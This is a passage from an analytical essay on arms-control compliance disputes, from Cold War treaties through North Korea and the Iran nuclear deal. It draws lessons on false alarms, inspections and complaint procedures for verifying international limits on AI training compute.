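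The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of which was run by an organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that his country stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox for use against the United States and its allies.

If the belief helped cause this expansion, a false alarm led one party to commit an enormous real breach. But the evidence that it did is only moderately strong. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records. People who took part in a secret violation have an obvious reason to remember thinking that the other side was cheating. Some surely did think so, since their superiors told them so and American agents wanted some Soviet officials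 to believe it, but interviews decades later cannot show how much the belief influenced the leaders who funded the programme.

According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas claim at a minimum that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of one anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same. They add that this belief "may have led" to the massive expansion of the anthrax programme. The whole Soviet effort lasted 65 years and began long before the convention, so a mistake about American conduct in the 1970s cannot explain all of it.

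The Soviet response also made no sense as retaliation. Moscow hid its weapons, so they could not have persuaded the United States to stop a programme even if one had existed. They make more sense as a way to keep up with an imagined rival, or as something Soviet officials wanted anyway.

The American deception shows why exaggerating one's strength is risky. A developer that hinted at a huge secret training run to deter a competitor could give that competitor a reason to start a real one.

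### North Korea's empty tunnel

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and the United States gave the country heavy fuel oil and other benefits. International inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which North Korea could have extracted plutonium for bombs.

In the late 1990s the United States noticed a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from the main nuclear complex. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that workers had removed so much soil that some analysts thought the site could hold a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant. Nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system.

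North Korea first claimed that the site was for storing food and demanded $300 million to let Americans see it. A government hiding a reactor might have demanded that much to keep the Americans out, but a poor government with nothing to hide might have done the same because it needed money and knew they wanted access. After months of talks, North Korea dropped the demand in March 1999. The United States offered a pilot potato-growing project and continued to send large amounts of food, which it insisted was purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association.

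Fourteen American experts visited the site that May. They found an unfinished tunnel complex, most of it bare rock, with no nuclear equipment. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the US government concluded the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor. A second team visited a year later and found the site unchanged (U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000)).

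Before the first visit, a Republican congressional aide told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that it would "undoubtedly" show nothing. He pointed out that North Korea had thousands of caves and that the larger question of a secret weapons programme would remain. He was right about the limits of a single inspection. The State Department acknowledged that construction was not far enough along for anyone to expect relevant equipment, so the visit could not show what North Korea had planned to put there.

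But the visit did remove a specific reason to abandon the agreement, and Washington obtained it with some potatoes and a few months of negotiation. The tunnel was empty, and if Washington had stopped its fuel deliveries because of the photographs, it would have given up the plutonium freeze.

### The enrichment charge of 2002

Enriched uranium is a second route to a bomb, and it does not require a reactor. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with intelligence that it was acquiring materials for enrichment. They then announced that the North Koreans had admitted to a programme. North Korea publicly denied this for years.

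The United States responded by cutting off the fuel oil. North Korea then left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and resumed plutonium production, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Continues Denial of Enrichment Program*. It also expelled the international inspectors, and in October 2006 it exploded a plutonium bomb.

In early 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the top intelligence official on North Korea, told a Senate committee that in 2002 US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that North Korea was acquiring what it needed for "a production-scale program". They still believed a programme existed, he said, but only "at the mid-confidence level" (KPBS, 2007).

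Journalists disagreed about what this meant. The Irish Times' *US officials uncertain about N Korea's nuclear capability* reported that the claim behind the nuclear stand-off "may have been mistaken". DeTrani then clarified that the agencies still believed North Korea had pursued enrichment, and were less certain only about whether it was still doing so (SpaceWar's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*).

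These accounts are easier to reconcile if the claim that North Korea bought equipment is separated from the claim that it was running a plant. The evidence for the purchases was good. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, maintained that North Korea had bought a number of parts but admitted that Washington didn't know how far the programme had got. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that intelligence officials did not know where the programme was based and had become less confident about its scope.

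In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which makes it very unlikely that the 2002 charge was a simple false alarm. But North Korea had eight years to build the plant, and for most of that time it was under no agreement with the United States, so the plant is weak evidence of how advanced the programme was in 2002.

The American response was a mistake even if the charge was correct. The suspected enrichment programme had produced no known bomb material, while the frozen fuel rods were ready to use. By ending its side of the agreement, the United States gave North Korea a reason to restart the programme that was closer to producing a bomb. The United States could have insisted on inspecting the suspected purchases while keeping the plutonium freeze, though North Korea might well have refused.

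A party to an AI pledge could face a similar choice. If A suspects that B is generating prohibited training data, releasing both sides from the limit on training runs would probably do more damage than the suspected breach.

### SALT II and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The U.S. Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would observe its limits. In May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by them, citing Soviet violations as one reason. The United States exceeded one of the limits that November.

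The evidence for those violations was mixed. The treaty allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. The United States accused the Soviet Union of building a second, the SS-25, but the Soviet Union called it a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13. Deciding who was right depended on technical comparisons with the SS-13, which the Americans had never examined directly. The United States also objected to Soviet encryption of missile test data. The treaty prohibited encryption only if it impeded verification, so each side could judge for itself how much data the other needed.

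A much stronger charge concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. The treaty required each country to place new early-warning radars along its borders, facing outwards, where they could warn of an attack but would be less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior. The Soviet Union nevertheless built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The United States had little doubt that the radar existed, because it was 30 storeys high.

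Moscow claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, and accused the United States in return. A Soviet government brief, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, points to a large new American radar at Thule in Greenland, outside US territory. These countercharges did not make the Krasnoyarsk site legal, and even prominent American supporters of arms control rejected the Soviet explanation. Arms Control Wonk (2019) names Robert McNamara, George Kennan and Gerard Smith among those who publicly criticised Moscow over Krasnoyarsk.

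The United States stayed in the treaty, but in August 1988 its negotiators said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until Moscow demolished the radar. They also threatened to declare a material breach, which would have allowed Washington to withdraw (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international space research centre, but the Americans insisted on demolition.

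Pride probably prolonged the dispute. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the Americans were determined to make the Soviets admit a major violation, and the Soviets were just as determined not to. An easier way to back down might have ended the dispute sooner, although the admission was later useful to historians.

On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar was "an open violation of ABM", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He had already told the US secretary of state that it was an early-warning radar, put in Siberia for convenience and to save money. The Americans were therefore right that it broke the treaty, but those who had feared a hidden system for fighting a nuclear war were probably wrong about its purpose. Workers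 had begun to dismantle the radar by May 1990.

Gorbachev had a strong reason to give in because he wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces. The radar was also a single large object, and demolishing it removed any advantage it had given the Soviet Union. An AI developer that admitted to a prohibited training run could delete the model, but its rival would have trouble confirming that no copies remained.

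### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia claimed that the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and accused the United States of violating the treaty too.

In December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers accepted the American finding that Russia had breached the treaty, and the United States withdrew the following August. The allies' agreement makes the charge more credible because they had seen American intelligence that the public had not, but much of the evidence remains secret. Although the United States was right, it could not save the treaty, because Russia would neither admit the breach nor give up the missile.

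### Comparing the disputes

| Dispute | Signal | Response | What later evidence showed | Effect on the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold test ban | Seismic estimates above 150 kilotons | Accusations and demands for new verification | Mostly false alarms; slight overshoots possible | Limit held, but approval came only in 1990 |
| Biological weapons | American deception, added to older suspicions | Secret Soviet production | False alarm, with an uncertain influence on Soviet decisions | Moscow broke the convention |
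| Kumchang-ri | Excavation, dams and a pipeline | Negotiated visit | False alarm | Survived |
| North Korean enrichment | Purchases of equipment | End of fuel deliveries | Purchases well supported; scale in 2002 unclear | Collapsed |
| SALT II | A new missile and encrypted test data | Abandonment of the limits | Still disputed | Lapsed in 1986 |
| Krasnoyarsk | A radar in the interior | Refusal of new agreements until its demolition | Moscow admitted the breach | ABM Treaty survived the dispute |
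| INF | Tests of a cruise missile | Withdrawal after years of complaints | Allies accepted the charge; Russia denied it | Ended in 2019 |

The survival of an agreement had little to do with whether the accusation was true. The test ban outlasted more than a decade of mostly false accusations because both sides kept to the limit while they argued. The INF Treaty ended over a charge that was probably correct.

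The accuser's response seems to have mattered more. At Kumchang-ri and Krasnoyarsk, the United States made a specific request that the other side could meet, and kept its own promises while it waited. In the enrichment and SALT II disputes, it gave up its own restraint before the evidence was settled. The INF case is a reason for caution about this pattern, since the United States complained for about five years without result before it withdrew.

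Seven disputes are far too few to support a general rule, and they are not independent. The United States was a party to all of them, and its disputes with the Soviet Union in the 1980s affected one another. Historians know a lot about arguments in Washington, much less about decisions in Moscow, and very little about those in Pyongyang. They are also less likely to write about a suspicion that two governments settled quietly, so the best-known cases may make suspicions of cheating look more destructive than they usually are.

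Governments also sometimes accuse a rival of cheating because they already dislike the agreement. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this happened with the test ban, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations emphasised the uncertainty of seismic evidence to avoid a complete ban on testing. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for an environmental group that campaigned against nuclear tests. But they also quote a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, who wrote that some officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for detecting secret tests, and because the more time negotiators spent on it, the longer these officials could "stave off demands" for a complete ban.

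A Reagan official could have sincerely distrusted Moscow and also disliked test bans, and each opinion could have reinforced the other, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to these agreements came from misreading the evidence and how much would have happened anyway.

An accuser's willingness to seek better evidence can help in judging its motives. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then it had invaded Afghanistan, and the United States withdrew the offer because of new controls on exporting technology. The controls were a real obstacle, but a government worried mainly about Soviet cheating would have had good reason to make an exception. In the Kumchang-ri dispute, by contrast, American officials negotiated for months to get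 inside the tunnel, which suggests that they really wanted to know what was there.

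## The United States' exit from the Iran nuclear deal

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 because President Trump objected to the deal's limits, which he thought ended too soon and left out too much. Inspectors were reporting at the time that Iran kept within the main limits. Most of the arms disputes described so far began instead with a suspicion of cheating.

### Numerical limits in exchange for sanctions relief

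In July 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The deal limited how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. It also covered heavy water, which Iran could have used in a reactor that makes plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs.

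| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, weighed as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Enrichment capacity at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Heavy water | Estimated needs of 130 tonnes, or 90 once a redesigned reactor was running | 15 years |

Together, the limits on enrichment and stock kept Iran well short of a bomb. The permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, only about 7.4 kg of that is uranium-235. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* cites an inspectors' yardstick by which 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. That is about 26 kg of uranium-235 per weapon.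 According to Axios' *Trump decertifies the Iran nuclear deal, issues new sanctions*, the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, to 12 months or more.

In return, the United States and the European Union lifted nuclear-related sanctions on Iranian oil, banking, shipping and other trade. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and set terms for ending earlier UN sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked whether Iran was keeping to the limits and reported every quarter.

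A party that thought Iran was breaking the deal could use a complaint procedure lasting about five weeks. If it was still dissatisfied and considered Iran's conduct "significant non-performance", it could stop keeping its own commitments, ask for the return of UN sanctions, or both. Iran could also complain and then stop keeping its commitments. It stated separately that it would treat any reimposed sanctions as grounds to abandon them "in whole or in part".

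Iran gave up uranium and centrifuges, while the other parties gave up economic pressure, so the two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the exchange was fair. Two AI developers who both accepted a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would instead be giving up the same thing.

### The heavy-water overruns of 2016

Iran had 130.9 tonnes of heavy water in February 2016, according to a Reuters report reposted by Human Rights Voices (2016). It then reduced the stock, but inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. On 2 November the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, raised his concerns with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. By 8 November the stock had reached 130.1 tonnes, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016).

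It is debatable whether either overrun was a breach. The deal required Iran to make any heavy water beyond its needs available for export, but gave 130 tonnes only as an estimate of those needs, so Iran could argue that it was allowed slightly more while it arranged a sale. However, another paragraph of the deal rules out any "accumulation of heavy water" for 15 years. Murphy's Reuters story *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit* (2016) described the figure as a soft limit and reported that Iran planned to export five tonnes. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report* (2016) called the second overrun an unjustified violation because Iran could have poured the excess into a nearby river.

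The second overrun was smaller than the first, and Iran reduced its stock after each, though a suspicious government might have seen the start of salami tactics. Amano told his board that Iran should avoid such situations but had followed the rest of the agreement, according to JURIST's *IAEA* (2016).

### The refusal to certify in October 2017

An American law required the president to certify four things to Congress every 90 days. According to the National Law Review's *Administration Also Revises Russia Sanctions, Terminates Most Sudan Sanctions*, they were:

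- Iran was fully and verifiably implementing the deal.
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had cured any breach.
- Iran had done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
- The suspension of American sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's measures and vital to national security.

Inspectors could provide evidence about Iran's conduct, but no measurement could settle whether sanctions relief was proportionate. The Arms Control Association's *Trump’s “Decertification” Decision Sets Washington Up to Violate the Nuclear Deal* called that judgment subjective. Trump certified the deal in April and July 2017, but on 13 October he announced that he "cannot and will not make this certification". VOA's *Strengthening the JCPOA* (2017), a US government editorial, attributed his decision to the lack of proportionality.

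According to the news report *Trump Disavows Nuclear Deal, but Doesn't Scrap It* (2017), officials had concluded that Trump could not bring himself to keep certifying the deal, even if inspectors and his own intelligence agencies judged Iran compliant. They chose proportionality as the grounds for refusing because it let him show disapproval without making the United States the first to violate the agreement.

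The timing supports this account. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Sets U.S. Up to Violate Iran Deal* (2017), Trump had already said in July that he was unlikely to certify again, so another clean inspection report would probably not have changed his mind. He also accused Iran of "multiple violations", according to Fisch and Boucher's *President Trump 'Decertifies' the JCPOA* (2017), and the heavy-water overruns were among his examples. But if his government had considered the overruns serious, it could have refused to certify on the ground of a material breach.

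The refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions under an expedited procedure, which Congress did not do. The refusal itself didn't break the deal or restore any sanctions. The law firm Willkie (2017) explained that Congress would also consider legislation threatening to restore the suspended sanctions unless Iran accepted limits beyond those in the deal. In January 2018 Trump renewed the sanctions waivers again, but gave the European parties until May to agree on changes.

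### The arguments over leaving

Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and ordered the return of American sanctions. He did not first use the deal's complaint procedure to allege that Iran had failed to meet its commitments.

Supporters of the exit objected most to the sunset clauses, which set the dates when the limits expired. The 15-year limits began in January 2016, so from January 2031 Iran could lawfully have enriched more uranium, and to higher levels, after years of trade had strengthened its economy. In September 2017, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, demanded that the parties "Either fix it or cancel it" (Institute for Palestine Studies, *Quarterly Updates for (16 Aug 2017 — 15 Nov 2017)*, 2017).

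Accurate inspections would not have removed this problem, because after 2031 inspectors might have correctly reported that a much larger programme was within the rules. But the enrichment and stockpile limits still had more than 12 years to run, so there was time to negotiate an extension. By leaving, the United States put those limits at risk immediately. Trump's supporters expected sanctions to force Iran to accept a stricter agreement, but Iran never accepted one.

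They also complained that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Jones Day's *Trump Announces New Iran Strategy, Decertifies Iran's Compliance with Iran Nuclear Deal* (2017) describes the refusal to certify as part of a wider strategy against both. Sanctions relief gave Iran more money, some of which it could spend on missiles or allies abroad. Critics of the exit replied that the negotiators had limited the deal to nuclear activities, and that all of Iran's other activities would be more dangerous if it were close to having a bomb.

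Supporters of withdrawal also cited documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work, which Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018. Netanyahu presented them a week before the withdrawal. Iran had always denied having had a nuclear weapons programme, although the IAEA had concluded in 2015 that a coordinated effort existed before the end of 2003. Supporters said the archive showed that Iran had lied during the inquiry into its past work that the deal required, and had kept the knowledge for later use. Critics pointed out that the documents didn't show Iran exceeding any of the deal's limits.

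The archive helped inspectors identify some undeclared sites, and they found traces of uranium at several. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations because Iran had not explained such traces. Iran had therefore hidden nuclear work, though most of it dated from the early 2000s. The critics were still right that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits when the United States left.

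### Iran's steps past the limits

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and asked the Europeans to make up for the trade it was losing. American sanctions threatened foreign companies too, so few European firms were willing to do business with Iran. On the first anniversary of the withdrawal, Iran began announcing that it would stop complying with parts of the deal.

| Date | Iran's step |
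|---|---|
| May 2019 | Announced that it would stop observing the 300 kg and 130-tonne limits |
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kg, then enriched to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Dropped limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant |
| January 2020 | Declared that it would observe no operational limits on enrichment |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20% |
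| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% |

Iran claimed that the return of American sanctions had released it from its commitments, and offered to reverse its steps if it received the promised relief. It crossed the deal's limits gradually but openly, and inspectors confirmed what it had done. The United States and Iran each saw the other's moves accurately, so no perception error started their retaliation, even though it resembles the echo between two tit-for-tat players.

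The later steps also had other causes. Iran's parliament demanded enrichment to 20% after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and the move to 60% followed sabotage at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. In February 2021 Iran also reduced inspectors' access, which weakened the evidence about its nuclear programme as the programme became more dangerous. Talks on restoring the deal failed.

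### The European complaint and the strikes

Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's complaint procedure against Iran in January 2020, but it produced no settlement. That August the United States tried to bring back UN sanctions. Nearly all the other members of the Security Council said the United States had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

The IAEA board issued its finding on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had just declared, on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, which prevented the visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States struck three sites on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on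 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany (the E3) formally notified the Security Council by letter of Iran's "significant non-performance" (E3, 2025). This started the deal's snapback mechanism, under which the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote, so Russia and China could not use theirs to stop the sanctions from returning. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the UK* (2025). They require Iran to suspend enrichment altogether, according to a statement published by Iran Watch (2025).

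The three countries based their case on more than 60 IAEA reports. In a letter published by the UK government, they put Iran's stock at 8,400 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or more than 40 times the limit. Those figures are inconsistent, because the limit for uranium hexafluoride was 300 kg, and 8,400 kg is only 28 times that. The multiple is right if 8,400 kg is the weight of the uranium alone, for which the equivalent limit was 203 kg. A mistake like this could cause a serious dispute if a party were close to a limit, but Iran was far over it either way.

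Iran mainly disputed the Europeans' standing to complain, rather than the quantities. It said they had no standing because they had failed to keep their own commitments, and that Russia and China agreed. *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called the snapback illegal and stated that all restrictions under Resolution 2231 would end on 18 October 2025. The governments disagree about which UN resolutions are in force, largely because they disagree about whose earlier failure released the other side from its commitments.

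### The position in late 2026

Inspectors and Iran agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, according to an IAEA report published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. Shortly before the memorandum, The Week's *Iran, US on the brink of peace deal but hurdles remain* (2026) reported that the plan was to reopen the Strait of Hormuz first and negotiate nuclear limits later. The memorandum soon broke down in a dispute over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), and fighting in the Gulf continued into November.

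On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against. The council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran has told the agency that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Enikos' *Τραμπ* (2026) reports that Trump said on 12 November that the United States doesn't need a deal, and on 1 December that it no longer seeks one.

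In 2016 inspectors could detect an excess of 0.1 tonnes in a stock of 130. They now don't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. They also can't account for the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% that Iran had before the strikes of June 2025, though they believe more than 200 kg remains at one site. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This uncertainty does not show that Iran is building a bomb.

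The same report describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is thought to store enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the agency is presumably worried about Iran moving uranium towards the plant. The vehicles could also be there for repairs or to clear rubble. The United States left the deal without a false alarm, but the loss of inspections has made false alarms and missed breaches much more likely.

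### Objecting to the terms of a pledge

Better evidence can correct a false alarm, as it did when Americans visited Kumchang-ri. But more accurate measurements in Iran would only have given Trump more proof that Iran was complying with an agreement he considered bad.

An AI pledge could fail in the same way. Suppose A and B both stay below 10²⁷ FLOP, and an auditor they both trust confirms this every quarter. A's new leaders may still decide that the pledge favours B, because B is catching up through better algorithms or because it is selling military systems that the pledge doesn't cover. Chip sensors and network taps would not change their minds, since these would only confirm that B is complying.

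Dislike of the terms can also affect how a party uses evidence. A government that wants to leave a deal has a reason to call an excess of 0.1 tonnes of heavy water a violation, and a developer might do the same with a training run 0.1% over the limit. The parties could reduce this temptation by letting a party withdraw without alleging a breach, provided it gives notice and keeps to the limits until it leaves. They could also set dates for renegotiating the limits well before those limits expire. Renegotiation can still fail, as it did in early 2018, when Trump gave the Europeans four months to find changes he would accept and the two sides could not agree on what should happen when the limits ran out.

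## Complaint procedures between an alarm and a response

A party that must make a complaint before it retaliates has time to find out whether its alarm was false. The accused can explain, inspectors can collect better evidence, and the two sides may reach a finding that both accept.

In the suspicion-score example, 1,000 reviews of a rival that cheats 5% of the time produced about 42 correct alarms and 151 false ones at an alarm level of 60. Suppose A must inspect before retaliating, and inspections confirm 90% of real breaches but also 5% of false alarms. A then retaliates about 38 times with good reason and 8 times by mistake. If B never cheats, the chance that A wrongly retaliates at least once in three years falls from 87% to 9%. But A misses about four more breaches and loses the time the inspections take. These figures assume that whatever set off the alarm doesn't also mislead the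 inspectors.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The commission also handled complaints about the Interim Agreement of the same year, which froze the number of missile launchers and banned deliberate concealment from satellites. Each government sent a commissioner and a small staff to Geneva at least twice a year. They could discuss violations and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so one government could ask about a strange building without accusing the other. The talks were confidential, and no judge could settle a disagreement.

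In 1973 the US Air Force began placing large shelters over Minuteman missile silos while crews upgraded them. Soviet officials complained that the shelters hid the silos from satellites. The Americans replied that the shelters kept out bad weather. Both statements were true, and the SALT I agreement banned only deliberate concealment, so the dispute was about intent. In early 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half, and the SALT II treaty later banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification.

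In 1973 and 1974, the Americans noticed that a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air defences against ballistic missiles, because a country could otherwise secretly turn its air defences into a missile shield. The Soviets denied running such tests. The tracking stopped soon after the Americans complained, and in 1978 the commissioners agreed on what counted as a prohibited test.

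Another American complaint concerned new Soviet silos that might have been extra missile launchers. The Soviets said the silos were launch control centres, and by 1977 the Americans had seen enough evidence to agree. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers, before the Americans had raised the issue. They promised to finish by June and did.

In these cases the accused could change its conduct without admitting a violation. Waiting was also fairly safe, since neither side could gain a decisive advantage from a few shelters or one radar while the commissioners talked.

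The commission lost credibility after American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983. Soviet delegates denied that it broke the treaty, and the Americans could not outvote them. In January 1984 the Reagan administration began publishing reports on Soviet violations, which made quiet concessions harder. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger compared the commission to an Orwellian memory hole. His criticism was fair in the case of Krasnoyarsk, where six years passed between the discovery and the Soviet admission. But both governments could see that radar, so discussing the facts further would not have helped. The commission had done better with the SA-5 and the silos, where the facts or the rules were unclear and neither government had much to lose by giving way.

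### An inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a much stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop a frivolous request only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must let the team into the site within 108 hours of arrival, and the inspection lasts up to 84 hours. If the state gets the minimum notice and each later step takes the maximum time, the process takes about eight and a half days. The state can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors choose rooms at random.

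No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has repeatedly accused other members of violations. Governments have several reasons to hold back. A request may reveal what their spies know, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, they embarrass the accuser and appear to clear a state that may have moved the evidence. After nearly three decades without a request, the first one would also look extraordinarily hostile.

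Even the convention's milder procedure has produced little. In October 2021, 45 states formally asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia had ten days to reply and answered within days, largely with questions of its own.

The New START treaty of 2010 avoided this problem by making inspections routine. The United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, and together they made more than 300 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Neither government had to justify a visit, because making one did not imply an accusation. Parties to an AI pledge could likewise allow each other a yearly quota of inspections and expect each other to use it.

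### What the law allows after a breach

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". China is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

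A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would clearly be a material breach of a 10²⁷ limit, and a report filed a day late would not. A run of 1.02 × 10²⁷ is harder to classify because the limit is essential but the overrun is tiny, and Article 60 refers to the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. Article 60 also doesn't require a proportionate response. That requirement comes from the separate law of countermeasures, which lets a state temporarily withhold what it owes to bring the other state back into compliance.

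These rights depend on a real breach. A government that suspends a treaty because of a false alarm is itself violating the treaty, even if it sincerely believed the alarm. The International Court of Justice applied similar logic in 1997 to a dispute over dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia had been building works to divert the river, and Hungary terminated their treaty in May 1992. The court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October, so Hungary had acted too early.

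By this reasoning, B could build a data centre large enough for a prohibited run without breaching a pledge that only limits training. If A started its own prohibited run in response, A would be the first violator. The parties could give A a right to inspect such a site during construction, so that A can respond lawfully before B starts the run. Article 60 applies only to states, so companies would have to write these rights into a contract.

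### Decision bodies in the AI proposals

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of a governing Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Other powerful states could join the council, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Challenge inspections would be one way to find undeclared chips, and both governments would also keep checking each other independently.

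A council of two has the same weakness as the commission in Geneva. If its findings need both members' agreement, as lasting changes to the thresholds do, either Beijing or Washington could block any finding against itself. An error could also have worse consequences than the end of a pledge. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition impose sanctions and, if needed, disrupt a dangerous project, so a false alarm could lead it to sabotage a compliant data centre.

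In their paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues examine checkable claims, which would give an inquiry something definite to test. An example would be "No one trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP at this site last quarter", as opposed to "B is not racing". They also discuss how China and the United States could develop verification tools that both trust. Having such tools would save time after an alarm, because A and B would already have agreed on which ones to use.

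### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, and Beijing writes "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), the White House document doesn't name the agencies that will run the channel. InfoCom adds that the document gives no starting date and doesn't specify what each side would tell the other.

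Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a November speech that the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and to cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

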